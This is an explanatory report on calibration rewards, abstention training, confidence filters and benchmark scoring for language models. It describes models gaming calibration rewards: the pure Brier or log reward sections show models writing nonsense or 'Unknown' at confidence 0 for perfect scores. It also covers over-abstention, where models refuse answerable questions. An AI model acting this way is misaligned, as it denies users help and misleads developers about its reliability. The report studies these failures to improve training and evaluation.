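RLCR caused almost no loss of accuracy and greatly reduced the calibration error, though the error on other tasks remained large. A model can get a low calibration error by always reporting its average accuracy, but on the paragraph questions the RLCR model used the whole range of confidences. It gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time on these questions, compared with 50% after right-or-wrong training.

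A second model of the same size, trained only to judge the first one's answers, did nearly as well as RLCR on the paragraph questions, with an ECE of 0.07. On mathematics it was better than RLCR at ranking right answers above wrong ones (78% against 67%). RLCR's clearer advantages are that it needs only one model and that, after training on the paragraph questions, it ranked answers better on other tasks (68% against 58%).

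The reward improves calibration more than the written analysis does. The trained model's ECE on the paragraph questions rose only from 0.03 to 0.09 when it had to skip the analysis, and its responses were less than half as long. Writing the same kind of analysis lowered the ECE of the model with right-or-wrong training only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Results were mixed for two other models. On the paragraph questions, the ECE of OLMo 2 7B was 0.38 after right-or-wrong training and 0.09 after RLCR. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.36 and 0.23.

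In one variant, the model first imitated analyses that DeepSeek-R1 had written for 500 mathematics solutions. This improved its calibration, but its accuracy on other tasks fell to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. An instruction in the prompt not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%, so much of the loss came from miswritten answers rather than lost knowledge.

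### Perfect calibration with worthless answers

The correctness term in RLCR is essential. Without it, the expected reward for an honest report is −*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability that the answer is correct. This reaches its maximum of 0 only when the model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model often can't be certain to be right, but it can always earn the maximum reward by writing nonsense and reporting a confidence of 0.

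When Damani and colleagues tried this on a model that had been answering 63% of the paragraph questions correctly, its accuracy fell to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its ECE and Brier score were both a perfect 0. When they let the calibration reward change the analysis and the confidence but not the answer, accuracy was 62.0% and the ECE was 0.08, but the model ranked right answers above wrong ones only 53% of the time.

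A July 2026 comparison by Tan and colleagues covers more rewards. They trained three small open models on up to four collections of questions. When the reward was only the Brier score or only the logarithmic score, accuracy ended at 1% or less on every full test set. In the runs where a judge checked for abstention, the models abstained on nearly every question.

Adding a reward for correctness helps only if it is large enough. Suppose the Brier penalty has a weight *k*, so that the reward is *y* − *k*(*p* − *y*)². An honest attempt then earns

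*q* − *kq*(1 − *q*)

on average, and a deliberate error with a confidence of 0 still earns 0. The attempt is better only when *q* is above 1 − 1/*k*. With RLCR's weight of 1, that is always the case. With a weight of 2, the model does better to give up on any question where its chance is below 50%, and with a weight of 4 the limit is 75%. As the weight grows, the reward approaches the pure Brier score, under which giving up beats every uncertain attempt.

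The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on paragraph questions, some of which lacked one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer.

| Reward | Right, both paragraphs | Right, one paragraph | Right, neither | ECE | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 0.06 | 0.75 |
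| Correctness and Brier, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Correctness and logarithm, weight 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Correctness and logarithm, weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.005 | – |

The logarithmic reward with a weight of 1 does very well in the last two columns because the model answered "Unknown" to most questions. An "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated and easy to rank below a right answer. Developers therefore need to check accuracy alongside calibration, preferably split by difficulty, since a model that answers "Unknown" only to hard questions may still look fine on average.

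For example, in the last batch of training with a Brier weight of 2, the model tried one question eight times. It gave up six times, with responses such as "Unknown" and a confidence of 0. The other two times it guessed "Hog", with confidences of 60% and 70%.

The logarithmic score is riskier because its penalty has no upper limit. With a weight of 1, a model does better by giving up whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. No weight is safe at every level of confidence, but a small weight is safe if the developer also sets a minimum confidence. For the weight of 0.19 in the table, a minimum of 1/202 was enough.

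A reward that favours giving up doesn't always make a model give up. With a Brier weight of 2, the same 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy held steady on one mathematics collection, BigMath (67.1%, against 67.4% with the right-or-wrong reward), but fell to 0.02% on another, DeepMath. Tan and colleagues do not establish the cause. One possible explanation is the race between improving and giving up that Bottman and Oblomkov described. The model started well below 50% on both collections, and attempting a problem earns more reward than giving up only above that level. Under the right-or-wrong reward, it reached 67% on BigMath but only 42% on DeepMath, so practice could raise its average accuracy past 50% only on BigMath.

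Compared with right-or-wrong training, the model trained with a weight of 1 lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy on each of the four collections. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.32–0.57 to 0.02–0.12.

Even this reward gives a model little reason to attempt questions it will probably get wrong. At a 5% chance of being right, an attempt with honestly stated confidence receives 0.0025 on average, compared with 0.05 under the right-or-wrong reward. Before training, Qwen3 4B abstained on 27% of the questions that lacked both paragraphs. Training with the right-or-wrong reward reduced this to 6%, while the combined reward reduced it only to 25%. The user loses little if a model declines to guess at such odds, but the model also gets less practice on hard questions.

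Harsher penalties for overconfidence can lower accuracy. Tan and colleagues tested a reward that penalises a wrong answer at 95% confidence by 2.05 instead of 0.90. In theory, this reward never makes a deliberate error worthwhile. It did no harm on BigMath, but on DeepMath accuracy was 26%, compared with 41% for the Brier reward with a weight of 1. Tan and colleagues suggest that a harsh penalty favours low-confidence responses, which are less often right, so the model has fewer correct answers to learn from.

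### Turning reports into abstentions

The developer can use the model's stated confidence to withhold every answer whose confidence is below a threshold. Chow's rule gives the threshold based on how bad a wrong answer would be.

Damani and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, the set of rare facts. Asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, the RLCR model named "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence, and the model with right-or-wrong training named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud. A developer who withholds answers below a confidence threshold could stop the RLCR model's error by setting the threshold above 25%, but couldn't stop the other model's error at any setting. The developer can change the threshold for each use without retraining the model.

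This approach avoids the collapse described in the previous section because the model doesn't learn to abstain. In the earlier example, the model had a 25% chance of a correct answer on each of 80 hard questions and a 95% chance on each of 20 easy ones, and a penalty of 4.5 pushed it towards abstaining. The table shows the rewards RLCR would give for the same questions.

| Behaviour | Average RLCR reward | Average with a Brier weight of 2 |
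|---|---|---|
| Reports 25% or 95%, as appropriate | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Cannot separate the questions and always reports 39% | 0.15 | −0.09 |
| Gives up and always reports 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under RLCR, even the model that can't tell the questions apart earns more by answering than by giving up. It therefore keeps answering, and each answer provides feedback on how reliable its confidence reports are. With a weight of 2, that model would earn more by giving up, so the risk of a collapse returns.

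At a threshold of 82%, the model that always reports 39% confidence would show the user no answers. But the developer could restore them immediately by lowering the threshold, whereas the trivia model that Che and colleagues trained to abstain needed thousands of training steps to recover.

Damani and colleagues also compared RLCR with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold for answering at 50%. The model trained with this reward had an ECE of 0.31 on the paragraph questions and 0.35 on other tasks, much worse than RLCR's 0.03 and 0.21. To measure its ECE, they forbade it to abstain and asked it to state its confidence, which its reward had never scored. The test shows that training a model to abstain doesn't teach it to grade its confidence, but not which method is better at deciding what to withhold.

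### Reports that cluster at a few values

A confidence threshold is useful only if the model's reported confidence varies. If a model reports either 0.90 or 0.95 every time, all thresholds below 0.90 have the same effect. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found nearly this pattern in three open models before calibration training. Fewer than 5% of their responses had a reported confidence below 0.5, and confidence in wrong answers also clustered at high values.

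Reinforcement learning struggles to break up such clusters because it can reward only the reports that the model samples. The gradient for each report is proportional to how often the model gives it. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model reports 0.95 in 99% of samples and 0.3 in the other 1%. The honest report, 0.3, has an expected reward 0.42 higher, but the gradient that favours it is only 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.42, or 0.004. If the model gave both reports equally often, the gradient would be 25 times as large. In 72% of groups of 32 samples, the honest report wouldn't appear. A model that has stopped answering recovers slowly for the same reason, but a model with clustered reports still answers and can keep improving its accuracy.

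Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its expected calibration error (ECE), but the model got no better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Its stated confidence mostly shifted between a few high values. On a harder mathematics test, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The developer draws 50 responses to each question and gives each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that response's own result (1 or 0). If 40 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.4, which still averages 0.8. The model trains on equal numbers of examples for each target value. It learns to state low confidence from wrong responses without learning to imitate their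 reasoning. CalibSFT improved calibration and ranking for five reinforcement-learning methods on 16 tests, while accuracy stayed about the same. *RL-ARC* (2026) takes another approach and also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

### New kinds of question

ECE averaged 0.21 on other tasks but varied widely between them. The table shows the test results for the RLCR model that Damani and colleagues trained on paragraph questions.

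| Test | Share right | ECE, RLCR | ECE, right-or-wrong reward | Right ranked above wrong, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (rare facts) | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| GPQA (science) | 41.5% | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

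On SimpleQA, most of the model's calibration error must come from overconfidence, while on CommonsenseQA most must come from underconfidence. The ECE on SimpleQA was 0.34, and underconfidence can account for at most 0.12 of it, the share of right answers. The ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.30, and overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of it, the share of wrong answers. The model's stated confidence changed too little between easy and hard tests, as Qwen3-8B's did. A fixed confidence threshold would therefore let through too many wrong answers on rare facts and hide many right ones on everyday reasoning.

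The right-or-wrong model looks well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because it reports 85–100% confidence on everything and happens to answer about 90% of that benchmark's questions correctly.

The RLCR model was well calibrated on TriviaQA, so answering from memory is not enough to explain poor calibration. Its calibration was worst where it lacked nearly all the facts, which is where a user most needs a warning. Damani and colleagues expect more varied training questions to help. A developer can also check the model's stated confidence on a sample of questions from the intended use before setting a threshold.

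### What the number leaves out

A single confidence figure doesn't show whether the doubt comes from ignorance or from a possible slip, and Damani and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. But the model states its confidence after writing the answer, so it can lower the figure when it notices a mistake in its working. If it slips on one task in five, reporting 80% every time earns an average reward of 0.64, while reporting 100% for the right answers and 0% for the slips would earn 0.80. The reward therefore encourages the model to look for slips. If the model is instead right four times in five because it only half knows the facts, its working may contain no sign of which answers are wrong, and the best it can do is report 80%.

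The written analysis could explain the doubt, but the reward scores only the stated confidence. For the Jerlov Award, the analysis correctly pointed to missing information. In another example, the model had to count how many different films five friends had seen. It answered 71 instead of 63 because it did not subtract some of the films that several of them had watched together. The analysis attributed the confidence of 0.6 to the wording of the problem and did not identify the calculation error. A user who believed this explanation would have clarified the question instead of checking the arithmetic.

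A model's stated confidences can also be inconsistent when it answers the same question more than once. If only one answer can be right, the confidences it gives to different answers should add up to no more than 1. Damani and colleagues asked the same questions repeatedly and added up the average confidence for each distinct answer. On the paragraph questions the sums were close to 1. On other tasks they exceeded 1, so the model was still giving high confidence to contradictory answers, although the excess was smaller than for the model with right-or-wrong training. The stated confidences were still informative, since weighting each answer's vote by its confidence gave better accuracy than a plain majority vote.

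A model may use the confidence scale differently from how the developer intended. In several runs by Tan and colleagues, the average confidence settled at about 0.1 for hundreds of steps while accuracy improved, even though the written analyses often expressed high confidence. The model had probably treated the scale of 0 to 100 as one of 0 to 10, so its "10" meant certainty. The problem mostly disappeared when Tan and colleagues repeated the runs, and they left the faulty ones out of their main results.

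## Can abstention be learned from examples or read from a finished model?

Developers can also teach abstention without a reward, by training a model on examples where the response is "I don't know". Or they can estimate how likely each finished answer is to be right and withhold the doubtful ones. Two papers from October 2026 suggest that a good filter can do about as well as the best trained abstention, and it is easier to adjust.

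### Training on "I don't know"

In supervised abstention training, the developer asks the model questions with known answers, changes the target answer to "I don't know" for those it gets wrong, and fine-tunes the model on the result with the usual cross-entropy loss. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early and widely used version. Each model answered each question once. The training text then gave the correct answer to every question, followed by "I am sure" if the model had got it right and "I am unsure" if it had not.

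On three sets of unanswerable questions, the three trained models, which had 3 to 13 billion parameters, refused 87–99% of the time. The original models refused 2–28% of the time, although the prompt allowed them to refuse. This test can't show whether the trained models also refused questions they could answer.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) explains why such training works. When a training example concerns a fact the model hasn't learned, the model has little to connect the question with its answer. It can still lower its loss by learning what responses to unfamiliar questions usually look like, and it then responds to new unfamiliar questions the same way.

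To test this, they trained Llama 2 7B on three versions of the same trivia questions. The model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions said "I don't know" more often instead. The third version had the same number of "I don't know" labels placed at random, and the resulting model's abstentions did not depend on whether it knew the answer, so the labels have to match what the model knows.

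### When a slip is labelled as ignorance

One attempt per question is a poor test of what a model knows. Suppose a developer has 800 letter-counting questions, which the model gets right 95% of the time, and 200 multiple-choice questions about facts it doesn't know, which it guesses right 25% of the time. The table shows how many of each kind the developer would label unknown. With ten attempts, a question counts as unknown if fewer than half the answers are right.

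| Kind of question | Number | Unknown after one attempt | Unknown after ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter-counting | 800 | 40 | 0 |
| Missing facts | 200 | 150 | 184 |

After one attempt, 40 of the 190 "I don't know" labels are on counting questions, a task the model can do. If nothing distinguishes those 40 from the other 760 counting questions, the model can't learn to decline only them. As with abstentions added to pretraining text, it learns the average rate and says "I don't know" to about 5% of all counting questions, and 95% of the answers it withholds would have been right.

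The original R-Tuning format has a further problem with slips. If the model answers 2 when the right count is 3, the training text pairs the correct answer, 3, with "I am unsure". This trains the model to express doubt about a correct count, and the text never includes the wrong answer it gave.

Too much abstention is a problem in practice. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) cite results in which this kind of training lowered accuracy from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA and from 25% to 16% on Natural Questions. They blame two conflicts in the training data. Questions that look alike to the model can get opposite labels, as in the counting example. Labels can also go out of date, because further training changes which questions the model can answer.

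They checked the second cause by training Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered well. Among the multiple-choice questions where it had given the right option a probability below 50%, that probability rose for 69%, although the rise could be too small to correct the answer. The "I don't know" labels would not have reflected any of these gains.

CRaFT first draws ten answers to each open question and runs a trial round of training. It removes the "I don't know" label from questions that improved in the trial, and gives priority to those with the most varied answers when choosing "I don't know" examples from the rest. This should keep the model from learning to abstain on tasks where it slips only occasionally. But it will tend to leave self-consistent errors out of the "I don't know" examples, because answers that never vary look certain.

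### From questions to single claims

Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't catch recall failures, because these can depend on the question's wording. *Stick to What You Know* therefore tests each claim in a training response by asking five different questions and collecting two answers to each. A claim counts as known if at least two questions produce an answer that supports it and no more than two produce one that contradicts it. Another model then rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

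The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, one on 3,468 original conversations and the other on rewritten versions of them, then asked both models for biographies of 500 people. They used Wikipedia as the reference.

| Training responses | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
| Rewritten | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 |

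The rewritten data removed more than three quarters of the unsupported claims but also about half of the supported ones. Nearly all the refusals concerned people about whom the other model had made false claims. But on a second test with more varied topics, the model also refused to answer questions about some well-known topics.

Developers have also adapted this training to models that can retrieve documents. *R-Tuning* bases its labels on what the model can answer alone, whereas *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) bases its target on what the model can answer with retrieved documents.

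### What a model represents about its own knowledge

Abstention training can work only if something inside a model distinguishes known from unknown questions. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one such signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced which internal features (patterns of activity that correspond to concepts) led to a given response, and found a circuit that is on by default and makes the model say it has too little information to answer.

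When someone asks about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities switch this circuit off, and the model answers. The name Michael Batkin doesn't activate those features, so the model declines to say which sport he plays. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features themselves, the model said that Batkin plays chess. Changing the features changed the response, which is stronger evidence than a correlation.

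The circuit can misfire when the model has learned a person's name but little else about them. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he did not write, because his familiar name had weakened the default refusal. Questions about the birthdays of fairly well-known people could cause the same problem. The circuit also seems unlikely to help with slips, since a letter-counting question can consist entirely of familiar words. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

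A more common way to read such signals is a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal numbers whether its answer is right. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) compared probes on unchanged models with versions that also adjusted the model slightly through a small set of added parameters (LoRA). Training on about a thousand graded answers was enough to beat the usual methods based on prompts or repeated sampling. The probes on unchanged models carried over less well to new kinds of question than the versions with LoRA.

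Good predictions of correctness don't prove that a model is reading its own knowledge. Kapoor and colleagues found that capable models could also learn to predict other models' errors without seeing inside them. The training may therefore partly teach which questions are hard for language models in general. That is useful for deciding which answers to withhold, but it would miss gaps particular to one model.

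### Comparing methods at equal coverage

A model that abstains more usually makes fewer errors, even if it chooses poorly which answers to withhold. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore compare the error rates of two methods only when both answer the same share of questions.

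They first compared TruthRL with filters applied to the same starting model. One filter used the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and another used *semantic entropy*. To compute semantic entropy, this filter samples ten more answers, groups them by meaning and calculates −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the ten. The entropy is 0 if all ten agree and 0.50 if they split into groups of eight and two. The filter withholds the answers with the highest entropy.

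At equal coverage, a method can lower the error rate only by giving better answers or by choosing better which ones to withhold. If *W* is the number of wrong answers before abstention and *A* the number of questions answered, then

error rate = (*W* − net corrections − wrong answers withheld) / *A*

Net corrections are the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers that it made wrong. The table shows net corrections for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, with the published percentages converted to counts per 1,000 questions. Each method answers 727 of them.

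| | Token-probability filter | Semantic-entropy filter | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before abstention | 398 | 398 | 398 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 119 | 237 | 235 |
| Right answers withheld | 154 | 36 | 38 |
| Net corrections | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Error rate among the 727 | 38% | 22% | 16% |

TruthRL seems much better than the weak filter at abstaining on the right questions. The strong filter does this just as well, and TruthRL's remaining lead comes from the 45 corrected answers. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, an average of 84.6% of the answers that semantic entropy withheld were wrong, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL.

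The split counts a withheld answer as right or wrong according to what the starting model would have said. TruthRL's training may have changed whether some of those answers would be right, but the comparison can't detect this because the model gives no answer when it abstains.

### Train for accuracy, then filter

If the advantage of abstention training comes from better answers, a developer could train for accuracy alone and add a filter afterwards. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call this TAPS. They trained each model with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, then fitted a probe to the trained model. They compared TAPS with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, a 2026 reward method meant to prevent runaway abstention. Each row of the table compares error rates at the same coverage as the method in the first column, averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set.

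| Trained abstention | Its error rate | Semantic-entropy filter on the starting model | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |

The semantic-entropy filter had a lower error rate than R-Tuning in all nine cases, even without accuracy training. In the *R-Tuning* paper, Zhang, Diao and colleagues reported that learning uncertainty worked better than filtering by agreement among ten answers, which seems to contradict this result. But the score they used rises both when a model ranks its answers better and when more of its answers are correct, and their trained models were also more accurate. They also used a graded confidence score, while the 2026 comparison treated every "I am unsure" as an abstention.

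TAPS has a smaller lead over TruthRL. Across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, TAPS had the lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons and was 1.5 percentage points better on average. The whole lead came from Qwen3-8B, where TAPS was 5 points better. On the other two models, it was 0.3 points worse. The two methods seem to choose when to answer, and to answer, about equally well, so these results don't clearly show that filtering is better.

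TAPS has a clearer advantage in control, because the developer can choose any coverage by moving the threshold. The three TruthRL rewards should have set the confidence threshold at 25%, 50% and 75%, but in eight of the nine cases the trained models' coverage differed by less than five percentage points. A likely cause is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which hides the size of a penalty in many groups.

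A developer can also add a probe to TruthRL, but the probe can only withhold more answers. On Qwen3-8B, this combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage but did worse than TAPS near TruthRL's own coverage.

Accuracy training can damage the signals a filter needs. On Llama 3.1 8B, it often made token probabilities, semantic entropy and the model's judgement of its answers much worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Probes degraded less, probably because the researchers fitted a new one after the training. Each model was also trained and tested on the same kind of questions, so the results don't show how well the probes would work on other kinds.

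### A learned selector and a change of questions

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of changing the questions. It scored Qwen3-14B's responses 1 − *t* for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, where *t* is the confidence threshold. One approach trained the model on this score with reinforcement learning. The other left the model's answers unchanged and decided which to show.

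The simplest filter used the probability the original model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was true. A calibrated version adjusted this probability using 500 separate questions. The *learned selector* was a copy of the model with added LoRA parameters, trained on 8,000 graded answers, four to each of 2,000 trivia questions. Having several answers per question let the selector learn to tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question, which labels attached to whole questions can't teach.

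The table shows results on 2,000 other TriviaQA questions, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%. Answering everything correctly would score 25 points per 100 questions.

| Method | Points per 100 questions | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold stated in the prompt | −14.1 | 79.4% | 42.9% |
| Best of four reinforcement-learning variants | +0.9 | 27.6% | 22.1% |
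| Filter, not calibrated | −7.5 | 71.0% | 35.7% |
| Filter, calibrated | +2.4 | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Learned selector, calibrated | +4.2 | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | – |

At the 65% threshold, the selector and the calibrated filter each answered about 40% of the questions, but the selector's error rate was 16% and the filter's was 23%. Both chose from the same answers, so the selector must have picked correct ones more often. The extra labels alone don't explain the difference, because the result hardly changed when Terven and colleagues used the same 8,000 labels only to readjust the old confidence score.

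The reinforcement-learning variants differed in how training grouped the answers and used the thresholds, but no difference in their results was consistent across three repeated runs. Training covered only 504 questions, a quarter of the number available to the selector, so the low scores don't show that reinforcement learning can't teach abstention.

The selector did less well on NQ-Open, a set of real search questions. It scored −1.2 points per 100 questions, better than the calibrated filter's −3.1 but worse than never answering. It ranked right answers above wrong ones much better than the filter did, but its calibration came from TriviaQA and made its confidence too high. At the 65% threshold, 46% of its answers were marked wrong, when at most 35% should have been.

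Strict grading explains part of this. ChatGPT proposed labels for 150 responses and one person checked them, which revealed 40 correct responses that the exact-match grader had marked wrong. Correcting these raised the selector's score on NQ-Open to about −0.4, too close to zero to tell whether answering was worthwhile.

### Costs on both sides

Both approaches withhold some right answers. In the TriviaQA example, TruthRL and the semantic-entropy filter each withheld right answers to nearly 40 questions in 1,000. A filter can withhold far more if its confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones poorly. For this reason, the calibrated filter on Qwen3-14B could rarely justify 85% confidence, and at that threshold it showed two answers out of 2,000, although at least 45% of the model's answers were right.

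Trained abstention adds no computation when the model is in use, and saves some whenever the model declines to answer. Semantic entropy needs ten extra answers per question and up to 45 pairwise comparisons of their meaning. A probe adds almost nothing per question, but it needs graded answers and must be refitted whenever the model changes. The labels for supervised abstention training also go out of date when the model changes. In the Qwen3-14B study, a reinforcement-learning run took about two hours. A selector run took less than 40 minutes, after nearly two hours of preparing answers for all the selectors.

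A developer who generates ten extra answers could also take a majority vote, which would correct many slips instead of withholding them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the extra answers only to score the original one, so their comparison doesn't include the gain from voting.

A filter also needs a *held-out set* of graded questions, not used in training, to set its threshold. On TriviaQA, calibrating with 500 such questions turned the simple filter's 7.5-point loss into a 2.4-point gain. But if only a fifth of those questions pass the threshold, the developer has 100 answers to estimate the error rate from. If 15 of them are wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 23%. The questions also have to resemble those users will ask, as the results on NQ-Open show. A model trained to abstain can run without a held-out set, but the developer needs one to know how often the model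 declines questions it could have answered.

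## How should a test score a withheld answer?

How a test scores "I don't know" can change which of two models ranks higher, even if both know the same things. Suppose both take a test of 100 short questions. On 64 of them, each model is confident, gets 60 right and slips on 4. Neither knows the answers to the other 36. One guesses and gets 9 right, while the other abstains.

| | Guesses when unsure | Abstains when unsure |
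|---|---|---|
| Right | 69 | 60 |
| Wrong | 31 | 4 |
| Withheld | 0 | 36 |
| Plain accuracy | 69 | 60 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 69 − 93 = −24 | 60 − 12 = +48 |

Under plain accuracy, the guesser wins by nine points. With a penalty of 3 per wrong answer, it loses by 72 and would have done better to leave the whole test blank. Because one guess in four is right, the two models tie at a penalty of one third, where both score 58.7, and the guesser falls behind at any higher penalty.

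### Nine of ten leading benchmarks give no credit

Kalai and colleagues checked how ten widely used benchmarks score "I don't know". They took the benchmarks from four public leaderboards as of June 2025. Nine give no credit for abstaining: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR, BIG-Bench Hard, MATH, Omni-MATH, IFEval, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Most of them compare the answer with a key. SWE-bench runs software tests on the model's code and scores a wrong patch the same as an admission that the model has no fix.

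The tenth, WildBench, has an AI grader rate replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions are to give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user in any meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors. An invented answer can therefore score higher than an honest refusal on this test too.

Tests that credit abstention existed in 2025, some of them in the same collections. But Kalai and colleagues argue that adding another specialised test changes little while the scores developers compete on reward guessing. The survey documents this incentive but doesn't measure how strongly developers respond to it.

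### Stating the threshold in the question

They propose adding the scoring rule to each question, with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The September 2025 version lists the penalty at 75% as 2, but the formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) At *t* = 0, mistakes carry no penalty and the instruction is to make a best guess.

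The 2026 version mostly uses an equivalent rule, with 1 point for a right answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for a mistake. With *t* at 75%, the abstaining model in the example gets 60 + 0.75 × 36 = 87 points and the guesser gets 69. Subtracting *t* from the average score and dividing by 1 − *t* turns these into the +48 and −24 in the table.

Penalties for mistakes are an old idea. India's engineering and medical entrance exams have used them, and so did earlier versions of the American SAT. The proposal adds that the model sees the scoring rule before it answers, as exam candidates do, and that testers apply the rule to mainstream benchmarks instead of new ones.

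Asking the same questions at several thresholds also tests what Kalai and colleagues call *behavioural calibration*. A model has it if it abstains exactly when its chance of being right is below the stated threshold. (The 2025 text mistakenly has "greater" here.) The tester can check this without confidence figures. For example, a model should be right between 50% and 75% of the time on the questions it answers at a 50% threshold but declines to answer at 75%.

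In early 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested the rule on four models, using the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Each cell shows points per 100 questions, first without the safeguard and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
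|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

Judging by the first two columns, the safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% of questions to 14% but also lowered its accuracy by seven points. A developer who selects models by accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the question stated the rule, the safeguard helped every model at every penalty.

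In the third column, wrong answers carry no penalty, so abstaining is pointless and the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The small gains there come from a second attempt, not from abstention. They show that a developer no longer has to choose between a cautious model and a high accuracy score, provided the model can tell from the question which one is wanted.

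Without the safeguard, stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they didn't abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

An older comparison shows how far accuracy can mislead. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that o4-mini got 24% of the SimpleQA questions right and 75% wrong, while the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on the rest. In a later run, GPT-5-mini again had the lower accuracy, 16.0% against o4-mini's 20.6%. That gap came from abstaining rather than from knowing less, because when the question included an instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63% to 1.5% and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%.

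### Risk–coverage curves

A penalty scores one rule for when to answer. If the model also gives a confidence for each answer, a *risk–coverage curve* shows the results for every confidence threshold a developer could set. The tester lowers the threshold step by step and, at each step, plots the error rate of the answers shown (risk) against the share of questions they cover (coverage). The table gives these values for the calibrated and overconfident models from the first section, with 100 answers at each level of confidence.

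| Answers shown | Coverage | Risk, calibrated model | Risk, overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence only | 33% | 5% | 10% |
| 80% and above | 67% | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| All | 100% | 25% | 35% |

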